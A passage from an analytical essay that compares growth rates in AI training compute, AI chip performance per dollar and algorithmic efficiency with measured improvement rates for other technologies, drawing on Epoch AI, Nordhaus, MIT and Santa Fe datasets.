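The predicted rate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. The method separates slow technologies from fast ones reasonably well, but it ranks the fast ones poorly. Optical telecommunication has the highest measured rate but only the seventh-highest predicted rate. Electronic computation ranks ninth by measured rate and first by predicted rate, and its predicted rate is about three times the measured one. The regression was fitted to these 30 domains, so errors are likely to be larger for other technologies.

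The prediction error for electronic computation matters most for AI because this domain has the highest centrality of the 30, at 0.763, which makes it the measured domain closest to the fast software domains. By the equation, a prediction of k = 1.421 requires a centrality above 0.8, and k = 2.288 requires about 0.9. The twenty fastest predictions are therefore all extrapolations beyond both the highest centrality in the training data and the highest measured rate, k = 0.651.

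If the method overestimates the twenty fastest domains by as much as it overestimates electronic computation, their corrected rates would be between about 0.46 and 0.74 (growth factors of 1.6 and 2.1), and most or all of the gap between software and the fastest measured hardware would disappear. One domain is weak evidence for a correction of that size. The choice of metric may also explain part of the mismatch, because the measured series for electronic computation counts operations per second without dividing by cost. But no measured domain supports the view that predictions above k = 1 are about right.

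The highest rates are also sensitive to technical choices. In the patent application, the top rate is 262 percent when predicted from the centrality of cited patents and 230 percent when predicted from the centrality of the domain's own patents. Most domains' rates change little between the two methods (the standard deviation of the changes is 6 percentage points), but one changes by 122 points. The gap between the preprint's 228.8 percent and the published 216 percent is small by comparison.

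A predicted rate is also hard to check because it isn't tied to a specific metric. The measured k for batteries refers to energy per kilogram, and anyone can check it against new batteries. The regression pools 30 such metrics, only some of which include cost, and predicts a rate of improvement in performance generally. TechNext describes k as the yearly improvement in performance per cost, which is narrower than the range of metrics in the data. To test the prediction for a domain such as "dynamic information exchange", someone would first have to decide what to measure.

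Supply Side Liberal recommends some caution about the predictions and sensibly suggests testing them by picking domains at random and studying their productivity in detail. *Dataset for article- Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2021) restricts its files to people who request access for academic purposes, so outside researchers can't freely inspect all the underlying numbers.

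### What the predictions imply for AI

Image analysis, one of the domains that overlap with AI, has a predicted rate of 42.1 percent in the preprint (k = 0.421, growth factor 1.52). This is slightly higher than the measured rate for processor chips and far below the rates of the twenty fastest domains. The prediction uses patents only up to June 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design used in today's large language models.

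Later researchers applied the method to nearly 20,000 AI patents granted up to 2020. Among applications of AI, the predictions ranged from k = 0.10 (growth factor 1.1) for brain-computer interfaces to k = 1.96 (growth factor 7.1) for natural language generation, the production of text by computers. Computer vision had k = 0.47 (growth factor 1.6). The high rate for text generation looks right in hindsight. However, the predicted rates for neural networks and deep learning were below the average for AI's technical branches, and well below the rate for rule-based machine learning. That ranking looks wrong, because deep learning has since driven most of the progress in AI, including in text generation.

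Patents are a particularly incomplete record of AI. Developers often publish new methods in papers or release them as open-source code, and they keep others secret. Patent offices also take years to grant patents, by which time the leading models have changed. TechNext's forecasts exclude breakthroughs outside the patent record.

The predictions still weaken the case for calling AI an outlier merely because it improves faster than the measured domains. An AI quantity that triples every year (k = 1.10) would easily rank first in the MIT set, but it could rank no higher than twenty-first among the preprint's 1,757 domains. If the preprint's predictions for software are three times too high, the AI quantity would rank first there too. Fast improvement may be common in software, but the evidence for this is predictions from a regression trained almost entirely on hardware.

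## Why growth in training compute is mostly growth in spending

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020 (k = 1.61), according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. That is about two and a half times the rate of optical telecommunication, the fastest domain in the MIT set. But roughly three quarters of the growth comes from developers spending more on each model, so the figure isn't comparable with the rates in the datasets.

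### How fast training compute is growing

Researchers estimate a model's training compute in one of two ways, both described in OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They can count the additions and multiplications needed to process one training example, then multiply by the number of examples the model goes through. Or they can multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012 that trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, the two methods agree to within 10 percent. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a modest error compared with the roughly 10,000-fold growth in training compute since 2020.

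Epoch AI uses much the same methods. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, using the language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Its current estimate has a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times growth a year (k = 1.39 to 1.79). An earlier fit to 42 models, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, gave growth of 4.8 times a year (k = 1.57) and accounted for 91 percent of the variation.

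There is little data on closed models after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the series has few recent points. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10^23 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Those two points alone give growth of 4.2 times a year (k = 1.44), near the low end of the interval.

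Estimates for other periods and groups of models vary more widely.

| Models | Period | k | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known large results (OpenAI's 2018 analysis) | 2012–2017 | 2.45 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
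| Ten largest language models at release | 2020–2024 | 1.61 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |

All but the first row come from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. It found that growth in training compute at the frontier slowed around 2018, though the date and size of the slowdown depend on how the line is fitted. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could expand them quickly until they reached about 10^22 operations and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

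OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is still widely quoted, but it covers only the years up to 2017. The series ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI found that including AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 170 times as many operations as Grok 4 did.

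### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three physical sources, using models that were among the ten largest at release. The table's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Source | k | Growth factor | Range | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 0.52 | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 0.43 | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
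| Faster chips | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to about 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The two figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend comes from a different subset of models. For the models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.3 times a year.

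Using more chips and running them for longer both cost money, and together they account for nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute. They multiply the chip-hours in a run by about 2.6 each year (k = 0.95). The gain from faster chips also requires some extra spending. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did at launch in 2016, so a developer that buys the same number of newer chips needs a bigger budget.

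Part of the gain in chip speed comes from lower-precision arithmetic. Chips can do more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits, and models can still learn from these rougher calculations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the gain from lower-precision formats at a factor of eight over ten years, which is k = 0.21 (growth factor 1.23). The saving is real, but 8-bit and 32-bit multiplications count equally towards training compute, so some of the growth in training compute consists of operations that each do less.

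### The same growth in dollars

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train and Grok 4 about $500 million, in 2023 dollars. Grok 4 cost about 250 times as much and used about 1,600 times as much compute. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 5.5 and 7.4, so higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute between the two models, and cheaper computation for the rest. Epoch AI rounds these costs heavily, so the share due to spending could be anywhere from about 70 to 80 percent.

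The fitted trends don't always add up to the full growth in training compute. If chips deliver 1.37 times as much computing power per dollar each year, close to the 1.35 that Epoch AI used in a study of training times, then k = 0.315, about a fifth of the 1.61 for training compute. Epoch AI's trend for the cost of training large models, which grows 2.4 times a year, gives k = 0.875, or another 54 percent of the total. Together they account for growth of only 3.3 times a year, which leaves k = 0.42, or a factor of 1.5 a year, unexplained.

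Part of this gap arises because the cost data begin in 2016, while the fivefold trend begins in 2020. The gap shrinks to 0.24 using the slower growth of the ten largest models since 2018 (k = 1.43). Better utilisation could explain some of the remainder, since utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year (k = 0.10) among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates. Lower precision could account for the rest if the figure for performance per dollar assumes a fixed number format. Longer training runs can't explain the gap, because Epoch AI charges each model for the share of the cluster's life that its training takes up, so a longer run already counts as a higher cost.

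The gap disappears with the newer figures on the November 2026 dashboard. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year (k = 1.25) and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 (k = 0.40), for a product of 5.2. Chips then account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The close match is partly luck, since the chip trend covers only 2023 to 2025. The 90 percent interval for the chip trend, 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, allows a share between 19 and 31 percent.

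In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar division with rounder numbers. They combine hardware that improves by a factor of 1.5 a year with investment that grows by a factor of 2.5, so training compute grows about fourfold a year. On their figures, hardware supplies 31 percent of that growth.

### Whether training compute belongs in the ranking

If nobody improves a technology, its improvement rate should be zero, but training compute could still grow quickly. If chips had stopped improving in 2020 while developers kept multiplying their spending by 3.5 each year, training compute would still have grown at k = 1.25, nearly twice the rate of optical telecommunication.

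Most measures in the datasets avoid this problem by dividing by cost, weight or volume. The Santa Fe researchers also collected production figures for each product, but they used growth in production to help explain why costs fell and didn't count it as improvement. Growth in training compute is more like their production figures than their improvement rates.

The history of training compute also suggests that most of its recent growth didn't come from better chips. OpenAI extended its series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012 (k = 0.35, growth factor 1.41), roughly in line with Moore's law, so better chips could account for nearly all of the growth in that period. Since 2012 training compute has grown at least four times as fast, while chips have improved at roughly their old pace. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers finding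 ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

The best argument for including training compute in the comparison is that using more chips took real engineering. Even with unlimited money, a developer couldn't have trained Grok 4 in 2012. Until 2014, most of the large results in OpenAI's series used between one and eight graphics chips, because few researchers had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, but adding chips brought diminishing returns. Faster connections between chips and new training methods, such as processing very large batches of examples at once, then let developers use more. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, traces the growth from 800 chips for a Google model in 2016 to 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Some later models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5,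 trained across more than one cluster.

Performance per dollar already reflects some of this engineering. If better networking and fewer breakdowns raise utilisation, the share of time chips spend calculating, each dollar buys more useful operations. Adding the utilisation trend to the chip trend gives k of about 0.49 (growth factor 1.64), still less than a third of 1.61. This probably understates the engineers' contribution, because keeping utilisation level while a cluster grows twentyfold is an achievement. Measuring the growth in cluster size would credit them with more, at k = 0.38 (growth factor 1.46) between Rahman's two models, but cluster size depends on budgets as well as engineering, and nobody has separated the two.

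Another objection is that the datasets aren't consistent about size. The MIT set measures processors and memory in transistors per chip, which rises when manufacturers make the transistors smaller or the chip bigger. Its measure of electronic computation, operations per second, rises if someone builds a larger machine. If these measures count, it may seem arbitrary to leave out training compute.

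Processors and memory improve at least as fast in the Santa Fe cost data as in the MIT counts per chip, so their high rates don't depend on leaving out cost. Dividing training compute by cost, however, reduces its k from 1.61 to about 0.4.

Training compute also depends on how long a run lasts, because a run that continues for another month uses more compute. Most of the MIT measures describe what a device can do, such as the number of transistors on a processor, which doesn't change with how long the device is used. Epoch AI calculated how much compute frontier models would have used if every run had lasted exactly one year. On that basis, compute grew 3.2 times a year (k = 1.16), with a 90 percent interval of 2.3 to 4.3, instead of 4.8 times. That would still top the MIT list, so a ranking that corrected for the duration of runs but not their size would put AI first largely because developers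 had bought more chips.

### Total computing capacity and the limits on spending

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (k = 0.92), down from roughly 6 in 2023 (k = 1.79). Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock of AI computing power, which includes chips sold in earlier years, grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022 (k = 1.19).

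Spending also accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip purchases, adjusted for inflation, total about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold rise. Over the same period, the performance that a dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold.

The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation. If two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples, they'll have about 80 percent within five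 years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the total.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

This pace would soon become very expensive for the industry as a whole. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the total, fourfold annual growth in their computing power would require investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Even just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.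 According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by five large technology companies was already on course in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

Money, chip supply and the length of training runs all limit training compute. According to Epoch AI, the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Training runs are approaching a practical limit on length because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one whose run is already under way. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029.

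Developers could respond by adding chips faster, but that would put more pressure on budgets and supply. If budgets, run lengths and utilisation all stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, which now multiplies by about 1.49 each year (k = 0.40).

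## Computing power per dollar, from early computers to AI chips

Computing power per dollar is the part of training compute that measures improvement in the technology itself. For AI chips, it has grown at k = 0.40 (growth factor 1.49) since 2023. That rate would rank them fifth among the 30 MIT domains and fifth among the Santa Fe technologies. Ordinary computers improved considerably faster between 1985 and 2006.

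### The cost of calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power in his index is that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how fast they could add and later ones by formulas and benchmark tests, then linked these measures into a single index. Because errors can build up across the links, he checked the index by timing simple additions and multiplications on a Dell computer. The direct test made the Dell 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

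To estimate costs, Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its use, assuming a 10 percent real interest rate, 10 percent yearly depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. He then added estimates of operating costs. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion from 1850 to 2006, or k = 0.19 (growth factor 1.21). Nearly all of the fall came after 1945.

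| Period | Main machines | k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum-tube computers | 0.451 | 1.57 |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum-tube, then transistor computers | 0.425 | 1.53 |
| 1965–1975 | Transistor computers | 0.363 | 1.44 |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors and the last transistor computers | 0.216 | 1.24 |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 0.743 | 2.10 |
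| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 0.608 | 1.84 |

A microprocessor is an integrated circuit that holds a whole processor. The rates come from a regression in which the slope can change at the start of each period. Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 are large compared with their statistical errors, so how the other periods rank by rate is uncertain.

Burroughs, which made mechanical calculators, reported in 1909 that its machine added a column of figures six times as fast as a clerk working by hand. But as late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five contests.

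Computing power per dollar didn't always grow faster after a new kind of machine appeared. The microprocessor arrived in 1971, but growth from 1975 to 1985 was slower than in any other decade after World War II, and Nordhaus could not explain why. The fastest growth came in a later decade, when the basic design of computers hardly changed.

Dividing the record at 1980 instead gives k = 0.37 (growth factor 1.45) for 1945 to 1980 and k = 0.64 (growth factor 1.90) afterwards. The later rate is almost the same as the MIT set's rate for optical telecommunication, but nearly twice its rate for electronic computation, which is 0.330. The MIT series covers a longer period and does not include price.

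Nordhaus's rates are also much higher than official ones. The US government's price index for personal computers fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.286 a year from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's estimate of the price of computing power fell at 0.575 a year from 1990 to 2002. The official index covers the whole machine, including parts that probably got cheaper more slowly than computation did. In 2005, for example, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Figures for AI chips count only computation, so Nordhaus's series is the closer comparison.

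### Exponential or faster than exponential

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee studied information technology by tracking functions, such as storing or transforming information, across every machine that performed them. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compared those results with new ones for energy. Calculations per second per dollar grew at k = 0.309 (growth factor 1.36) between 1890 and 2004, with a 95 percent interval of 0.284 to 0.334. Calculations per second, not divided by cost, grew at 0.368 (growth factor 1.44). Information storage and transmission improved at 0.19 to 0.26, and the energy technologies at 0.03 to 0.13.

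Their rate for computing per dollar is lower than any of Nordhaus's postwar rates except the one for 1975 to 1985, because the average includes half a century of mechanical calculators. A single exponential accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of performance, but when data rise by many factors of ten, a line can fit them closely and still miss a change in the growth rate.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked for such a bend in all six of Koh and Magee's information technology series. They fitted a curve that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

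ln Q(t) = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the straight line α + βt. Differentiating it gives the improvement rate at time t:

k(t) = β / (1 + λ(α + βt))

If λ is negative, the denominator shrinks over time and k rises, so the doubling time, 0.693/k(t), gets shorter by the same amount every year. Nagy and colleagues found a significantly negative λ in all six series, so information technology had improved faster than exponentially over the long run. The curve can't continue forever, because the doubling time would eventually reach zero and performance would become infinite.

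Two other curves fit about as well. One joins two exponentials at a break, which is close to Nordhaus's account of a jump around 1945. The other is an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. Nagy and colleagues could reject constant growth but could not choose between the alternatives, and unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat the breaks as technological revolutions. The same data can support many different accounts when an analyst is free to choose the segments.

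Bad data is unlikely to explain the acceleration. Nordhaus warns that estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three, but an error that large, spread over the 95 years to 1945, would change k by only about 0.01, while measured k rose from 0.006 to 0.451. It is less clear whether the rise was sudden. Either way, the decades after 1945 are a better standard for judging modern chips than the average since 1890, which is too low.

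Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, argues against the idea that computing improved so steadily only because chipmakers planned around Moore's law. Computing had already improved about ten-million-fold before Moore made his prediction, and more than 40 other long-term series follow exponentials that nobody had forecast. This is good evidence that exponential progress can happen without a forecast, but weaker evidence about the exact rate after 1965, which industry plans could still have influenced.

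### The slowdown in general-purpose processors

Until about 2004, chipmakers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat stopped them from raising clock speeds much further, and they began putting several processing cores on each chip. Extra cores help with work that divides into parallel tasks but do little for a single task.

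*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's record to 2022 using processor benchmarks and prices. The speed of single tasks improved more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks a system could finish in a given time kept rising at its earlier pace until about 2015. The cost of computation continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly from the mid-2010s. Performance per processor, not adjusted for price, rose about a hundredfold after 2000, or k of roughly 0.2 (growth factor 1.2).

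Grace (2017) reported a sharper slowdown. The price of computing used to fall tenfold in about four years (k = 0.58, growth factor 1.78), but on the two measures she trusted most, the same fall now took about twelve (k = 0.19, growth factor 1.21). She described the underlying data as a mess of conflicting numbers, so the second rate is rough.

Koh and Magee's data end in 2004, and the acceleration they show has not continued in ordinary processors. AI developers mostly use graphics processors and other specialised chips, which perform huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. Stalled clock speeds affect these chips much less.

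### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar for 24 AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025, including chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For each quarter, it adds up the peak speed of all the chips sold and divides by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars, so chips that sell widely count for more. It measures speed in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

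The average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. An exponential fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year (k = 0.40), with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent (k = 0.31 to 0.51). An earlier estimate of 37 percent (k = 0.315) is near the bottom of that interval.

The growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023 (k = 0.21), and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024 (k = 0.65). The 2023 to 2024 rate would put AI chips fourteenth in the MIT set, and the 2024 to 2025 rate would put them level with optical telecommunication. Comparing only the first and last quarters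 gives k = 0.33, because the first quarter of 2023 was slightly better value than the three that followed.

Epoch AI's figure is based on the average purchase, whereas the MIT rates are based on record-breaking products. Google's TPU v6e, which entered the data in the third quarter of 2024, offered about 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, and no chip in the sample had offered more by the end of 2025. The record would therefore have stayed flat over those five quarters, while the computing power per dollar of the average purchase more than doubled.

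The TPU's lead depends partly on how Epoch AI prices it. Google didn't sell the chip to outside customers, so its price in the data is what Google paid its manufacturing partners. NVIDIA's prices include its relatively high profit margin. A shift in spending from NVIDIA to Google can therefore raise average computing power per dollar without any chip getting better.

NVIDIA's main products, which all have market prices, provide a simple check on the full trend. The H100 of early 2023 delivered 0.80 units per dollar, on a scale where the same chip at its 2025 price scores 1, and the GB300 of late 2025 delivered 2.33. This gives k = 0.39 (growth factor 1.47), almost the same as the full trend. Part of the gain came from the H100 getting cheaper rather than from better chips. Its computing power per dollar rose 25 percent over the period because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation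 reduced the dollar's value.

### How measurement choices change the rate

Of the differences that simple arithmetic can show, number precision makes the largest. Counted in bit-operations, a GB300 delivers about 37 times as much per dollar as NVIDIA's P100 did at its launch in 2016. Over nine years, that gives k = ln(37)/9 = 0.40 (growth factor 1.49). If a developer used 16-bit numbers on the P100, uses 4-bit numbers on the GB300, and counts every operation equally, whatever its length, the GB300's operation count is four times higher. The gain is then 37 × 4 = 148 times, which gives k = ln(148)/9 = 0.56 (growth factor 1.74).

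The higher rate applies to a developer whose models work equally well with 4-bit numbers. A developer who still needs 16-bit numbers gets 0.40 at best, and less if the newer chip reaches its full rating only with shorter formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) holds precision fixed, using peak speed with 32-bit numbers throughout. This excludes the benefit of shorter formats and probably understates what AI developers gain.

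Earlier computers became more precise over time, from only 16 bits per number in some early machines to 32 or 64 in later ones. One of the formulas Nordhaus describes gives machines credit for longer numbers, so part of the historical improvement came from precision that AI developers are now giving up. Measuring in bit-operations, as Epoch AI does, treats the two trends consistently, so 0.40 is the better figure for a historical comparison.

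Purchase and rental prices give the same k if the rental price is a fixed share of the purchase price. Nordhaus's assumptions put interest and depreciation at 20 percent of the price, spread over 2,000 hours, which gives a $26,000 chip a capital cost of $2.60 an hour. AI chips run for many more hours and may lose value faster, but applying the same assumptions to every chip multiplies all the prices by the same number and leaves k unchanged. A rental price can give a different rate if electricity, buildings or the owner's profit change at a different pace from chip prices. Suppose chips account for half the cost of an operation, and that half falls at k = 0.40 while the other half falls at only 0.10. The total cost then initially falls at 0.25. Epoch AI and Our World in Data leave out running costs, and Epoch AI's prices also exclude the rest of the server.

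Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum. A chip often runs slower because data can't move between memory and processor quickly enough, or because the software or the network limits it. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is especially important when a language model is answering users, since the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters to produce text.

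Useful output can also grow faster than peak speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Output per unit of peak speed rose by a factor of about 1.8 (k = 0.57). If performance per dollar grew at its usual 0.40 in the same year, capacity to run agents per dollar grew at about 0.97 (growth factor 2.6), faster than any technology in either dataset. This estimate is the best reason to think 0.40 is too low, but it covers one year and one kind of work, and some of the gain may have come from better software instead of better chips.

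Inflation is a smaller issue. Without an adjustment for it, Epoch AI's rate is 45 percent a year (k = 0.37). The adjustment raises the rate because a dollar spent in 2025 was worth less than one spent in 2023. Economists sometimes measure prices relative to wages instead, which raises Nordhaus's long-run rate from 0.191 to 0.206.

### Where AI chips rank

| Estimate for AI chips | k | Growth factor | Place in MIT set | Place in Santa Fe set |
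|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of 90 percent interval | 0.31 | 1.36 | 11th | 6th |
| Earlier estimate | 0.315 | 1.37 | 11th | 6th |
| Current estimate, not adjusted for inflation | 0.37 | 1.45 | 6th | 5th |
| Current estimate | 0.40 | 1.49 | 5th | 5th |
| High end of 90 percent interval | 0.51 | 1.66 | 2nd | 3rd |
| P100 to GB300, moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | 0.56 | 1.74 | 2nd | 3rd |

At the current estimate, AI chips rank just below memory chips (0.432) in the MIT set and just above 3D printing (0.376) and processor chips (0.363). The earlier estimate would have ranked them below processor chips. The two estimates are six places apart because several domains have rates between 0.31 and 0.40, where a small change in k moves a technology past many others. No estimate in the table puts AI chips first in either set.

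The history of computing provides the strongest precedent. Nordhaus's rate of 0.64 after 1980 is well above the top of Epoch AI's interval, and computers sustained it for a quarter of a century, while the data for AI chips cover only three years. His measure of performance changed several times, so the two rates aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, he found that personal computers' performance per real dollar on the WorldBench test improved at a rate of 0.52 between 1992 and 2002, still faster than the central estimate for AI chips. If AI as a whole is improving at an unprecedented rate, the price of its hardware is probably not the reason.

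### Shortages of chips and memory

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026 and demand still exceeded supply. High prices don't necessarily mean slow improvement. If a seller always charges twice what a chip costs to make, performance per dollar each year is half what it would be if chips sold at cost, but k is the same. A shortage lowers k only while it is raising profit margins or component costs.

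Memory could become a more lasting constraint, because its progress slowed long before the AI boom. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) quotes a computer architecture textbook on the capacity of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. For 20 years the capacity of new chips quadrupled every three years (k = 0.46, growth factor 1.59). From 1998 it doubled every two years (k = 0.35, growth factor 1.41), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (k = 0.17, growth factor 1.19). Capacity per dollar also slowed. If memory made up a third of the cost of an AI chip and stopped getting cheaper per operation, while the other costs per operation kept falling at a rate of 0.40, the total cost per operation would initially fall at about 0.27.

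A supply shock can interrupt even a very fast trend. The cost of hard disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and Muehlhauser and Rieber found that prices had stayed comparatively flat since.

Only a large shock of a similar kind would change the ranking of AI chips much. If chips had cost 25 percent more for the same performance by the end of the three-year period, k would have been about 0.07 lower, and AI chips would rank tenth in the MIT set. If prices had doubled, k would have been about 0.17 (growth factor 1.18), which would put AI chips near the middle of the MIT set but still sixth in the Santa Fe set, ahead of every chemical and household product.

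## Efficiency gains in machine learning and in other algorithms

By the usual estimate, the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds each year. This rate, k = 1.10 (growth factor 3), is nearly three times the rate for AI chips and higher than any rate in the MIT or Santa Fe data. It is also much less certain than the rate for chips. Published figures for algorithmic efficiency range from k of about 0.1 to about 4, and part of the measured gain seems to depend on training ever larger models. Some algorithms outside machine learning have improved even faster.

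### Two ways to measure algorithmic efficiency

The simpler method is to fix a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date. Fitting a line to the logarithm of that compute over time gives k. Only record-setting models count, as in the MIT data.

Researchers can also fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from compute, and add a term for time. In its simplest form this is

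S = a + b(ln C + kt)

where S is a capability score, C is training compute, t is the year, and a and b are constants. A year of progress then raises the score by as much as multiplying compute by e^k. This method can use models that set no record. However, it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year, and that a year of progress saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Researchers now dispute both assumptions.

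### From image recognition to language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI applied the simpler method to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They trained open-source versions of successive image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, so k = ln(44)/7 = 0.54 (growth factor 1.72). Over the same period, Moore's law would have cut costs by a factor of 11, or k = 0.34.

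The halving time was nearly the same, 17 months (k = 0.49), for the harder target of matching the performance of a later network, ResNet-50. The compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years (k = 0.58).

Rates over short periods were much higher. The Transformer, released three years after an earlier translation system, beat it with 61 times less training compute (k = 1.37, growth factor 3.9). AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go one year later with an eighth of the compute (k = 2.08). OpenAI's second system for the video game Dota 2 surpassed the first after three months with a fifth of the compute, a rate of k = 6.4 if sustained for a year. The first system to reach a new capability usually leaves easy savings for the next, so these intervals mostly cover the fastest improvement.

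Later estimates for longer periods also show faster gains than OpenAI's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) cites a 2022 analysis in which the compute needed for a given ImageNet score halved every nine months (k = 0.92). The 95 percent interval for the halving time, 4 to 25 months, includes OpenAI's figure. For language models, the standard reference is a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which fitted a scaling law with a time term to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (k = 0.99, growth factor 2.7), which most writers round to three times a year.

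### Why current estimates differ

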